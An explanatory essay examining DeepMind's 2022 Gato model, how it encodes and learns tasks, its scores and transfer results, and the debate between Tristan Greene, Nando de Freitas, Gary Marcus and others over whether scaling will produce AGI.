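# Tristan Greene's critique of DeepMind's Gato and of the claim that AGI was near

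## What Gato is and how the dispute began

In May 2022 DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, announced Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The technology journalist Tristan Greene admired the engineering but wrote that Gato was no step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, answered him on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

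Greene edited Neural, the AI section of the news site The Next Web. According to his profile at Live Science, *Tristan Greene*, he had started there as an intern in 2017, after ten years in the US Navy as an information systems technician and shipboard engineer. De Freitas's biography at Khipu, *Nando de Freitas*, lists a Cambridge doctorate on neural networks and professorships at British Columbia and Oxford before he joined DeepMind full-time in 2017. He was one of three equal senior authors on Gato and oversaw the project from its start. He has been at Microsoft AI since September 2024.

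Greene used "AGI" to mean an AI able to do and learn anything a human could, given the same access, and he added that it must pick up new things without prior training. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined it more loosely, as AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence. A machine that did every human job well only because its makers had trained it on each one might meet Marcus's definition but would not meet Greene's.

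### How Gato works

Gato is a transformer, the neural network design used in OpenAI's 2020 text generator GPT-3 and in most large language models since. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model, each token is a whole number that stands for a word or part of a word. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Gato has about 1.2 billion, which was small even in 2022, when Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion. DeepMind's team kept Gato small so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot.

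In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) added a way of writing games, pictures and robot movements in the same form as text. They cut text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. A button press on a game controller became a whole number below 1,024. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small additional network turned each square into the kind of number list that the transformer uses internally for every token.

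Robot movements are continuous quantities, so Gato's encoding converts them to whole numbers. For example, the torque on a joint, meaning the turning force its motor applies, might range from −1 to 1. The encoding divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.002 wide. A torque of 0.5 is three quarters of the way along the range, so it falls in bin 768, counting from zero. Adding 32,000 avoids overlap with the text vocabulary, and the torque becomes token 32,768. When Gato produces that token, software reverses the calculation and sends the joint a torque of about 0.5. Sensor readings can fall far outside −1 to 1, so the team compressed them with a logarithm before binning them. A reading of 10 becomes about 0.68, which is encoded as token 32,860.

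A recorded game or robot run then reads as one long line of tokens. For each moment there are the observations, a separator, and the action that the recorded player took; then the next moment follows. At every position Gato assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

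Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability Gato assigned to it based on the tokens before it. If Gato assigned the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The factor m(l) is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. So Gato learns to predict which button the recorded player pressed at a given screen, but it isn't trained to predict what the next screen will look like.

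Many of the tasks look alike to Gato because they use the same simulated body and inputs, and it receives no label identifying the task. The team therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another run of the same task. In the control tests, Gato by default started from the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. According to DeepMind's announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), it then works in a loop. Gato receives an observation and produces an action one token at a time, the game or robot carries out the action, and Gato receives a new observation.

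Gato can attend to only 1,024 tokens at once, and images use them up quickly. The block-stacking robot has two cameras, whose 128-by-128-pixel images are divided into a total of 128 squares per moment, so the context holds at most seven moments. At the robot's rate of 20 moments a second, that is about a third of a second. On the physical arm, the team shortened the context further to save time, but the network still overran each 0.05-second step by about 0.01 seconds.

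### Where the training data came from

For the simulated control tasks, the records came mostly from other AI systems. DeepMind's researchers had trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. For each Atari game, they trained an agent of a type called Muesli for 200 million steps and recorded roughly 20,000 of its games during training. One exception was BabyAI, a grid world where the player follows written instructions. Its records came from a scripted bot with information that an ordinary player lacks. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only runs whose total reward was at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained level, which excluded most of the unskilled early play.

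Gato learned by imitation from finished records and did none of this exploring itself. It received no rewards during training. The team chose imitation for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why a later version could not use reinforcement learning.

On average, control records made up 85.3% of each training batch, text from web pages, books, news and code made up 6.7%, and datasets that pair pictures with text made up the remaining 8%. The figure of 604 tasks seems to come from adding 596 control tasks to the eight text and picture datasets. Training took about four days and covered about 524 billion tokens.

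The new part was putting all of this into one set of weights. MIT Technology Review noted in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022) that DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and shogi, but had to forget one game before learning the next. Gato learned its tasks together and could switch between them. The magazine called this "a small advance but a significant one."

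### Scores on the trained tasks

Reed and colleagues scored each simulated control task on a scale where 0% matches random play and 100% matches the specialist that supplied the records. They ran Gato 50 times per task, and it scored over 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

That number travelled badly. The Malay Mail (2022) reported that Gato could outperform human experts in 450 tasks, when the "expert" was generally another program and the bar was half its score. The count also leans heavily on one source. DM Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, accounts for 254 of the tasks, and Gato did very well there. Averages for each domain give a more uneven picture:

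| Domain | What the player does | Tasks | Mean expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | follows written instructions in a grid world | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab | navigates 3D spaces in first person | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | handles objects with a simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0% |
| Sokoban | pushes boxes onto targets | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite | moves simulated bodies, given their physical state | 30 | 63.6% |
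| Procgen | plays randomly generated arcade-style games | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari | plays classic console games | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite Pixels | moves simulated bodies, given only images | 28 | 26.3% |

The Atari line looks worse than the headline result for the same games, in which Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 and at least doubled the human score on 11. The two results are consistent because the specialists play many of these games far above human level. A more telling comparison is with a second network of the same size, trained only on Atari, which beat the average human on 44 of the 51 games. Reed and colleagues read the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, but it also shows how much Atari performance Gato lost at this size by learning all its tasks at once.

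Gato had to use the real robot arm to stack blocks whose shapes were not in its training data. Gato, which also plays Pong, succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with one set of shapes and 50.5% with another. An earlier system built only for stacking succeeded in 23% and 39.3%.

Language was Gato's weak side. The DeepMind team called its captions and dialogue "rudimentary" and said its chat replies were often superficial or factually wrong. The team hand-picked the dialogues it published but not the captions, which are erratic. Gato described one picture as a man biting a kite on a construction site, and then as a parked truck with a kite painted on the back.

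### The exchange, May to June 2022

DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May 2022. The next day, Greene published *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*. He compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games and argued that nothing in the research paper pointed towards AGI. De Freitas posted his thread on 14 May, with a link that he introduced only as "Someone's opinion article." He argued that the remaining problems were ones of scaling, including size, speed, memory and data.

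Marcus, who had long argued that AI needed ideas from the study of the human mind, saw the thread when he woke and wrote a rebuttal that morning for the first issue of his newsletter. Greene then wrote a second piece for The Next Web, in which he reproduced the thread, quoted Marcus at length and reported that de Freitas had not changed his mind. Greene's third essay, *Why the heck does big tech think human-level AI will emerge...*, came out later in May and extended his criticism from Gato to the industry's faith in scale. On 2 June he condensed what he called his trilogy into an essay for the science magazine Undark, *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022).

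By then many readers had seen his view second-hand, in a stronger form than his own. Cuthbertson (2022), in the Independent article *'The Game is Over'*, wrote that the Next Web piece had claimed "humans will never achieve AGI." Those words are in Greene's headline, but the quotation left out "makes me fear", which came before them. In the text Greene declined to say never: "I wouldn't say 'never,' because that's one of science's only cursed words." He claimed that AGI now looked unlikely "in our lifetimes", and in Undark he guessed at the early-to-mid 2100s. Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI Capable of Completing a Wide Range of Complex Tasks* (2022) repeated the Independent's version word for word on 17 May. At Futurism, Al-Sibai, in *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept the time limit but turned his forecast into a certainty, with "no way" that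 human-level AI would arrive within our lifetimes.

De Freitas had opened his thread with the words "My opinion", but headlines in the Independent and Futurism attributed the view to DeepMind and to Google. DeepMind's announcement of Gato does not mention AGI.

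## Greene's case that Gato was no step towards AGI

Greene's main argument, made in his first essay for The Next Web, was that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved what he called the very first problem: "building an AI that can learn new things without training." He wrote that DeepMind had worked on AGI for more than a decade and OpenAI since 2015.

### Learning without training

That demand is too strong if taken literally, because people train too. Greene's example in Undark makes his meaning clearer. A robot with an AGI on a chip inside it could learn tennis as a person does, by swinging a racket and getting a feel for the game. It might have to practise for months, but engineers would not need to collect thousands of recorded matches and run a training procedure on them.

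Gato fails this test. Reed and colleagues would have preferred to teach it new tasks by in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. But in early trials on new environments, giving Gato a demonstration made no significant difference. The team blamed Gato's 1,024-token context. A full block-stacking demonstration has 400 moments and runs to more than 51,000 tokens, fifty times Gato's limit. A longer context takes far more computation because a transformer compares its tokens with one another, so fifty times the length means about 2,500 times as many comparisons.

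The team therefore turned to fine-tuning, which changes the weights. For each new task, it gave the network between one and 1,000 demonstrations and trained it for another 10,000 steps. For the Atari game Boxing, the team first trained a specialist program, as it had for the other games, and drew the demonstrations from the specialist's 2,000 best games. Gato could learn Boxing from ten examples only after another program had learned it more slowly.

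Greene was right about Gato. He also took its failure as evidence against the whole approach, but Gato's results don't support that conclusion. Gato could see only a fiftieth of a demonstration, so we can infer little from its results about what a similar model could learn from a whole one.

### A console with 600 games

Greene's best-known line was that Gato was more like a console that stores 600 games than a game that can be played 600 ways. He called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly." This description is wrong because Gato uses the same weights for all its tasks. Games stored on a console don't affect each other, but Gato's tasks can interfere with each other, as its Atari scores suggest.

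One implication of the analogy can still be tested. If Gato is in effect a bundle, its training on earlier tasks should not help it learn a new one.

In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023), the robotics researcher Eric Jang distinguishes two ways that training on one domain can help with another. Generalisation is how far the training improves results on the second domain straight away, and transfer is how far it improves them after fine-tuning on that domain. Jang remarks that researchers concentrate on transfer when their generalisation results "aren't super strong yet." The Gato paper's main experiments on new tasks measure transfer.

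Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from training. To save computing power, they used a version of Gato with 364 million parameters, about a third of full size. They trained one copy on all the remaining data, one only on data from the withheld task's domain, and one only on text and pictures. A fourth copy had no earlier training. They then fine-tuned each copy on demonstrations of the withheld task.

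| Withheld task | What the player does | Most useful earlier training | Text and pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | swings a pole upright on a moving cart | all data, then same domain | no benefit |
| Assembly | fits parts together with a simulated robot arm | all data, by a smaller margin | made results worse |
| Order of apples | collects green apples, then a gold one, in a 3D space | same domain; the rest added nothing | helped |
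| Boxing | plays the Atari game | none: the untrained copy did best | no benefit |

The first two rows count against Greene, since storing other games on a console doesn't help it run a new one better. The last two are closer to what he would have expected. The team suggested that Boxing looks too unlike the other data to benefit from it, and that pictures helped with the apples task because its 3D scenes look fairly natural.

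Oliver Sourbut, in *Gato's generalisation*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same experiments. Fine-tuning was fast when the earlier training included closely related tasks and slow when it did not, and unrelated tasks could make the results worse. Sourbut judged Gato no more general than the collection of specialists it had learned to imitate, though he was playing devil's advocate and warned that his considered view might differ. His summary slightly undersells the cartpole and assembly results, where adding data from other domains beat training on the task's own domain. But the gain may have come from other simulated bodies and arms, which are fairly closely related, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of Atari or text.

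Sourbut also guessed that, because each domain's data has a recognisable format, the network might identify the domain first and then use skills it has memorised more or less separately. Gato would then work like Greene's console, but within a single network. Sourbut called this the most speculative part of his account, and the one relevant figure in the Gato paper fits either view. It plots the network's internal activity on 11 tasks. Each task formed its own cluster, as we would expect if skills were stored separately, but the withheld cartpole task landed beside a related control task, which fits the idea that tasks share skills.

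Four withheld tasks are too few to settle the matter, and the evidence of harm comes mostly from one Atari game. On these tasks, Reed and colleagues compared Gato only with differently trained versions of itself. They left out an obvious alternative, which is to fine-tune the specialist closest to the new task. Anyone who already has the specialists could do this without training a Gato.

### Blue on green

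The best evidence against Greene comes from the real robot arm. Every stacking run in Gato's training data, simulated or real, put a red block on a blue one. The team now wanted the arm to stack a blue block on a green one, using block shapes that were also missing from that data. A person used a 3D mouse to steer the arm through 500 demonstrations in two hours and 45 minutes. The team fine-tuned the full-size Gato on these, mixing in a small share of simulated demonstrations because they improved the results.

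Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green task succeeded once in 200 attempts. That network reliably moved towards the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but it almost never made a stable stack.

No specialist program had to master this task first, and Gato usually succeeded with its earlier training but almost always failed without it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gato is a bundle of narrow models. However, the new task closely resembled an old one. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 successful runs with the real arm and 387,000 in simulation, so the result doesn't show that training on Pong or picture captions helped it stack blocks.

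A further test in simulation suggests that training on distant tasks didn't help much. Among 364-million-parameter networks learning to stack new shapes, the one trained only on stacking did best overall. Even a network trained only on the Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, beat the one trained on everything, both before any fine-tuning and after a great deal of it. Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robot tasks. They also found that larger versions needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, so a much larger Gato might have benefited more from its distant tasks.

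These results bear on a remark by Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives & Paintbrushes, which Greene quoted in his first essay. Cook said it might sound to an outsider as if Gato could also make a cup of tea or easily learn another ten or fifty tasks, "and it can't do that." He thought that writing text and controlling a robot, though they seem very different to people, differed in somewhat the same way as English and Python code, and GPT-3 could already handle both of those. Greene left out the rest of the remark, which Silicon Republic (2022) printed. In it, Cook called Gato "a nice bit of work" but no major stepping stone "on the path to anything."

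Cook's word "easily" matters because Gato could learn another task, at least one close to those it knew, but only with nearly three hours of human demonstration. That is little effort for a laboratory, but it is still far from a machine that can walk into a kitchen and work out how to use the kettle. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, was milder than Cook. In comments carried by the Malay Mail, he said that people who called Gato a major step towards AGI were "overhyping it somewhat."

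### Librarians

Greene, writing in Undark, compared deep learning models to librarians, who are "only as good as their training libraries." An AGI, he argued, would obtain its own data. It could also manage with a tiny database because it would work out which information mattered, much as a person decides what to focus on.

Greene combined two demands here, that a system gather its own data and that it learn quickly, but Gato's history shows that a system can meet one without the other. The specialists that produced its training data gathered their own data, but each Atari specialist needed 200 million steps. Gato did no exploring, yet it needed only ten demonstrations of new block shapes to match the system that supplied the demonstrations. A person learning tennis explores and learns quickly, while Gato could at best learn quickly on tasks close to its training.

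Sourbut questioned how efficient the arrangement was. DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, had learned Atari games without demonstrations. Its networks had about a million parameters, roughly a thousandth of Gato's size, and it used a quarter of the playing experience that Gato's Atari specialists had. The comparison is rough, because DQN needed a separate network for each game and Sourbut did not compare its scores with Gato's.

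Gato's training data consisted mostly of recordings of other programs at work. Greene thought it probably included the entire contents of sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The correction helps his argument, because text on the web already existed, whereas somebody had to build a program to play nearly every game before Gato could learn it.

The phrase "only as good as" goes too far, though. With 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of the new shapes, Gato did better than the system it was imitating. For that experiment, the team had given the network information about how well each recorded run went, so it could learn to favour the good ones. This was a real improvement on the library, but well short of discovering a new way to stack blocks.

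### Unreliable answers

In his second essay for The Next Web, Greene wrote that Gato, GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E all needed hard filters to keep them from biased output, and that none could produce solid results consistently. Gato's captions were indeed erratic, and the Malay Mail repeated an example in which the model gave Marseille as the capital of France.

His explanation was that human problems are often hard and "don't always have a single, trainable solution." That is true of many problems, such as how to comfort a grieving friend. But a network that predicts the next token doesn't need a single solution, because it spreads probability over many possible continuations, such as several captions that all suit one picture. The difficulty arises when developers want to train a model to give better answers than those in its training data. An Atari game has a score to train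 towards, but somebody has to judge which condolence letters are better. Greene had found a real problem in choosing what to train towards, but he gave no reason to think it insoluble.

### Monkeys, Turing and quantum brains

Greene's third essay for The Next Web challenged the wider belief that AGI will emerge once deep learning systems have enough data, parameters and computing power. He compared this belief to the infinite monkey theorem, by which a monkey hitting keys at random for ever will eventually type the works of Shakespeare.

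The monkey comparison is Greene's weakest. A monkey with 27 keys, for the letters and the space bar, has about one chance in 58 trillion trillion of typing "to be or not to be" on a given attempt, and it never improves. Training, by contrast, changes a network after each batch of examples to make plausible text more probable. Greene was more convincing when he wrote simply that it "is still just an assumption" that scale, even with better algorithms, will be enough.

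The essay's better argument is about measurement. No institution has the authority to declare that AGI has arrived, and experts disagree about the definition. Greene asked what would happen if DeepMind announced an AGI and Microsoft denied it. He also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine passes if it can fool people into taking it for human. Alex Dimakis, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had proposed counting a convincing ten-minute chat as human-level intelligence on a short timescale, and expected existing methods and scale to achieve it. Greene half agreed with the prediction, but thought it showed how little the test demanded. GPT-3 was already coherent in places, so he doubted that ten or even thirty minutes of convincing talk was far off.

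Greene ended by suggesting that brains may be quantum systems, in which case intelligence might not emerge easily from ordinary binary computers. A few lines later he said he was "99% certain" that human intelligence arose from quantum effects, but he offered no evidence. In one sense the claim is trivial, since all chemistry depends on quantum effects, as do the transistors in a binary computer. His conclusion requires the brain to perform quantum computations that ordinary machines cannot feasibly reproduce. He seems to have held the idea tentatively, since he called it "the fantasy I'm pushing."

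### Does success make AGI look further away?

Greene made his most unusual argument in Undark. Gato is not an AGI, yet it does many things that people once believed only an AGI could do. So as ordinary AI achieves more, he wrote, building a general agent seems harder.

The first two steps are reasonable, and they imply that the old tests were poor. If a machine can caption pictures without general intelligence, then captioning pictures was never good evidence of it. This doesn't show how much work remains. Only someone who had thought such tasks were the last stage before AGI should push their forecast back, because they had misjudged what the tasks required.

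If Gato had failed at its tasks, a sceptic would naturally have taken that as a sign that AGI was far off, so its success cannot be a sign of the same thing. Suppose that before the results a person puts the chance of AGI by 2060 at 30%, but would lower it to 20% whether Gato succeeded or failed. Then their real estimate was already 20%, and they learned nothing about the date from the experiment.

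A reader who commented under the Undark essay argued that if better training can get a machine through every test it fails, critics need a well-defined test that this kind of system could not pass even in theory. Greene's tennis-playing robot is a partial answer. It improves on the Turing test because the machine has to learn something while the examiner watches, so a large stock of prepared answers would not be enough. But Greene never showed that a larger or better-trained transformer couldn't pass it, and his case for "an entirely new conceptual approach" depends on showing that.

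### Greene's forecasts

Greene's forecasts for AGI varied over three weeks. On 13 May 2022 he wrote that it seemed unlikely to arrive "in our lifetimes." In the second essay he put it "decades more away — centuries, perhaps." By 2 June his best guess was the early-to-mid 2100s, or roughly 80 to 130 years off. These forecasts can just about be reconciled, but the second covers such a wide range that it would be hard to prove wrong.

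None of the essays derives a date for AGI. Greene thought AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, and there is no good way to calculate when someone will have it. Critics could also have a low opinion of Gato without expecting a long wait. Sourbut, who criticized Gato's claim to generality at least as strongly, thought it likely that artificial agents would make qualitative advances in general performance "this decade and next."

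## De Freitas's claim about scale, and its critics

Greene believed that AGI required an idea nobody had had yet. De Freitas thought researchers already had the ideas they needed and only engineering remained. His slogan drew most of the attention, but the list he attached to it changes its meaning.

### The thread line by line

In the thread, which The Next Web reproduced in full, de Freitas named eight things he wanted from future models. He did not explain any of them, but all eight apply to Gato.

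| De Freitas's item | What it means | Gato in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| bigger | more parameters | 1.2 billion, small for the time |
| safer | less likely to do harm | its makers called the tools for this "relatively underdeveloped" |
| compute efficient | more learning from each calculation | four days of training on a 16-by-16 grid of Google's AI chips |
| faster at sampling | quicker output | kept small so that it could control a real robot in real time |
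| smarter memory | better use of a longer past | 1,024 tokens |
| more modalities | more kinds of input and output | text, pictures and actions, but no sound |
| innovative data | new sources of training examples | mostly recordings of other programs |
| on/offline | learning from live experience as well as from fixed records | fixed records only |

Only the first item on De Freitas's list is size. He put "INNOVATIVE DATA" in capitals, perhaps because the web has no store of button presses and robot movements comparable to its text and pictures. Reed and colleagues suggested using online games, records of human drivers and YouTube videos, although a video doesn't show which button somebody pressed. They called finding suitable data "another research question on its own."

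De Freitas then wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver AGI, and gave S4 as an example of the research needed. S4 is a network design that keeps a running summary of a sequence, so a context fifty times longer takes about fifty times the computation, rather than 2,500 times as in Gato. S4 is not a transformer, so De Freitas was using "scaling" to cover even replacing Gato's central mechanism.

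De Freitas ruled out only one thing, research on symbols. A symbol is like the x in algebra, where the rule x + x = 2x holds whatever x stands for. Marcus had long wanted AI to combine neural networks with explicit machinery for handling such rules. De Freitas dismissed this as philosophy, saying that large networks had "no issue" creating and manipulating symbols themselves. Marcus replied that the image generator DALL-E 2 still had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube." He also noted that an older model did better on the same request. That weakens his example, because if another neural network can handle the request, DALL-E 2's failure may come from its particular design.

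At the end of the thread, De Freitas wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", with a cat emoji but no explanation. Futurism took this as an endorsement of Sutskever's suggestion that some networks might already be slightly conscious, but that reading is a guess. De Freitas also credited Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Geoffrey Hinton, who he said had taught him the lesson about scale a decade earlier.

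De Freitas did not think Gato was close to human level. Cuthbertson reported that when Alex Dimakis asked how far it was from passing a real Turing test, de Freitas answered "Far still." He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face." So he seems to have meant by "The Game is Over" that researchers had found the winning method but still had much of the work ahead.

### Three versions of the claim

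The slogan can mean that size alone is enough, so a large enough Gato would be an AGI. It can mean that size is enough when combined with the engineering work that makes up the rest of de Freitas's list. Or it can mean that AGI needs no new paradigm, only neural networks that learn from data, with whatever improvements they turn out to need.

De Freitas's list shows that he didn't mean size alone would be enough. His phrase about "scaling challenges" best fits the claim that size plus engineering would be enough, but he ended the list with an ellipsis, which leaves room for problems he hadn't named. As the list grows, the claim comes closer to "no new paradigm" and becomes harder to refute, because anyone can call the next advance engineering once it works.

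Greene mostly attacked the idea that size alone would lead to AGI, writing that "We'll need more than just… more." He added that he couldn't see how scaling would fix unreliable answers "even coupled with breakthrough logic algorithms", but he gave no argument for this. In Undark, however, he called for an entirely new approach, which contradicts the version of De Freitas's claim in which no new paradigm is needed.

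Marcus named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted at once that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. Cuthbertson gave newspaper readers a cruder version, writing that, according to de Freitas, Gato just needed to be scaled up.

### The bitter lesson

De Freitas was referring to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that general methods able to use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied mainly on special hardware and a fairly simple search through possible moves, and it succeeded where programs built around grandmasters' knowledge had failed. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself and surpassed the earlier AlphaGo, which had used human expertise. Speech recognition and computer vision followed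 a similar course. The lesson is bitter for researchers who spent years on the losing methods, but De Freitas called it sweet.

Reed and colleagues cited Sutton's essay as a reason for building one general network. Marcus thought Sutton was "only half right", nearly correct about the past but unreliable about the future. He noted that web browsers and spreadsheets still run on rules that people wrote. His favourite case was Flash Fill, which learns what a user wants from a single example and owes its success to classical programming.

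Sutton's lesson also supports Gato less than de Freitas implied. Sutton singled out two general methods, search and learning, and AlphaGo Zero used both on games it had played itself. Gato did no searching and copied other programs' play. Sutton has since become a critic of language models, which learn first by imitating human text, and considers them a dead end, according to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, an index entry for his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. So a person can accept the bitter lesson and still think the industry has chosen the wrong general method.

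### Gato's scaling curve

The direct evidence for de Freitas's claim came from his own team. Reed and colleagues trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They scored each network relative to experts, averaged the scores within each control domain, and then averaged across domains. Larger networks consistently did better after the same number of training tokens.

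Those three sizes span a factor of 15. Going from the largest to the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM would take another factor of about 460, which is a long way to extrapolate from three points. The averaging also gives Sokoban, a single task, as much weight as the 254 tasks in DM Lab combined. More seriously, the team tested the networks only on tasks they had been trained on. The curve shows that a larger network learns more of what its specialist teachers did. Greene was asking about tasks with no teacher. The closest evidence on that question is that larger versions needed fewer demonstrations to stack new block shapes.

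Supporters of scaling also argued that Gato's results were impressive because they were so unsurprising. A few years earlier, training one network on many Atari games at once had worked badly, and researchers had devised special techniques to stop the games from interfering with one another. DeepMind trained an ordinary transformer on Atari games, robot control, text and images, and it worked fairly well, much as one would have expected from the trend in other large models.

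A less exciting explanation is that Gato uses separate parameters for each kind of task. A tenth of its parameters would be about 120 million, which is plenty for most simple games and robot movements. Gato's uneven transfer between domains is compatible with either explanation.

Scaling trends are also expensive to follow, and could become unaffordable even if they hold. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error by a tenth. Halving the error then takes between six and seven such increases, or nearly four million times the computing power.

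Training a much larger Gato would have been the simplest test of whether the model needed only to be bigger, but nobody ran it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in 2022 that the lab was already working on a larger version. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern was unsure whether it would generalise remarkably, because a network with so many tasks to master must memorise a great deal before general skills become useful. In a later note, Gwern marked the outcome "Unknown" because Google had merged its AI laboratories after the success of ChatGPT and set them to building the language model Gemini, which ended the Gato research.

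### The critics of May 2022

Marcus mainly argued that the neural networks of 2022 still failed in ways that Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker had described in separate articles in 1988, despite billions of dollars of investment. He called it "sheer inductive folly" to assume that a strategy that had solved some problems would solve them all. That is fair, but his own argument was also inductive. An error that has survived 34 years of progress may still disappear, and a type of error can persist while becoming much rarer.

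Greene was pleased to find a sceptic inside DeepMind, the researcher Murray Shanahan, who had written that he saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would bring human-level generalisation. Gato's results support Shanahan's view. But his claim is only about scaling alone, so someone could agree with it and still accept the rest of de Freitas's list.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with de Freitas more deeply. In tweets collected in The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he called scaling necessary but not sufficient. He thought machines would also have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and predict the effects of their own actions. They would have to cope with a world that is only partly predictable, and plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones. "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how," he concluded.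 He also rejected the term AGI, arguing that even humans are specialised.

Gato illustrates LeCun's point about prediction, because DeepMind did not train it to predict the images that follow its actions. Reed and colleagues regarded image prediction as an interesting direction for later work. They could have tried it without a new paradigm, but LeCun wanted a more ambitious kind of prediction, over long periods and in abstract terms rather than picture by picture. He also wanted every missing piece to work with gradient-based learning, the method developers already use to train neural networks. Whether his programme counts as a new paradigm or as more engineering depends on how one defines a paradigm.

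Jacob Andreas of MIT made an objection closer to Greene's. He told MIT Technology Review that making models bigger would not give them "lifelong learning", meaning the ability to be taught something once, grasp its implications and use it in every later decision. The magazine also asked two of de Freitas's co-authors whether Gato was heading towards AGI. Jackie Kay compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market. Scott Reed thought most people in machine learning would avoid the question, and said "hopefully we get there someday."

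In the Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's researchers set a more modest goal. They expected that scaling up and refining the same approach would produce "a useful general-purpose agent", which they did not call an AGI. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* drew the same distinction, saying that Gato had confirmed its makers' hypothesis about learning many tasks but that it was unclear how far this success extended to more ambitious goals.

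### Three ways scaling might fail

Marcus returned to the subject in late 2022, this time describing his target as the belief that AGI might come from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". He complained that de Freitas had never replied to him. He thought scaling might fail for any of three reasons.

One was a shortage of data. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had published a proof suggesting that language models would need an infeasible amount of text to learn what sentences mean. Marcus conceded that it made too many assumptions "to be taken as gospel." The supply of human text is still limited, but developers now also train models on attempts that the models generate themselves. Reed and colleagues described a version of this in 2022, noting that a trained agent in a simulator can produce huge amounts of good data. This kind of training works best where software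 can easily check the attempts, so Marcus's worry still applies in areas where it can't.

Computing power might also run out. Marcus was contributing to a manuscript that estimated that scaling models to master BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. The estimate depends on how efficiently models and chips use power, which has kept changing. The limit had not stopped Google by October 2026, when the company still credited extra computing power for its gains.

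Finally, some important abilities might not improve with scale. Marcus's example was understanding implied meaning. If somebody asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply means no. Laura Ruis and colleagues had tested language models on exchanges like this. The best scored 80.6%, and for most of the models greater size made almost no difference. That was good evidence that size alone was not enough. But Marcus also treated 80% as a level that models would approach and never pass, which one round of tests on 2022 models could not establish. Current chatbots can readily explain the gloves reply. His more general worry is harder to dismiss, because success on any number of tasks does not prove that models will succeed on the next one.

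### What drove progress after 2022

Gwern attributed the advances up to 2022 "almost entirely" to hardware and to making better use of it. These two contributions are hard to separate. If a laboratory quadruples its computing power and finds a method that gets three times as much from each calculation, its effective computing power grows twelvefold. There is no single correct way to divide the credit for that increase, especially if the laboratory needed the larger machine to discover the method. Gwern also expected the race for more parameters to pause, because DeepMind's Chinchilla research had shown that the largest language models were undertrained for their size. The case for relying on size alone was therefore already weakening in the month that de Freitas wrote his thread.

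The largest change of method since then combines reinforcement learning with longer reasoning. Developers give a language model problems whose answers software can check, let it write long attempts, and adjust its weights to make the successful ones more likely. The trained model can then write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a new question. Google DeepMind made this a separate research programme. The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"* introduces Jack Rae, whom the Gato team had thanked for advice on its code, as the technical lead for "thinking and inference time scaling."

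With this method, a model can improve at hard problems without gaining parameters, so size alone cannot explain recent progress. Size and engineering together explain it better. De Freitas's term "on/offline" covers reinforcement learning, and the faster sampling he called for matters more when each answer needs thousands of tokens. He did not mention long reasoning, however, and it would be generous to credit him with predicting it. Computing power remains central, but developers now also use it for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning on each question.

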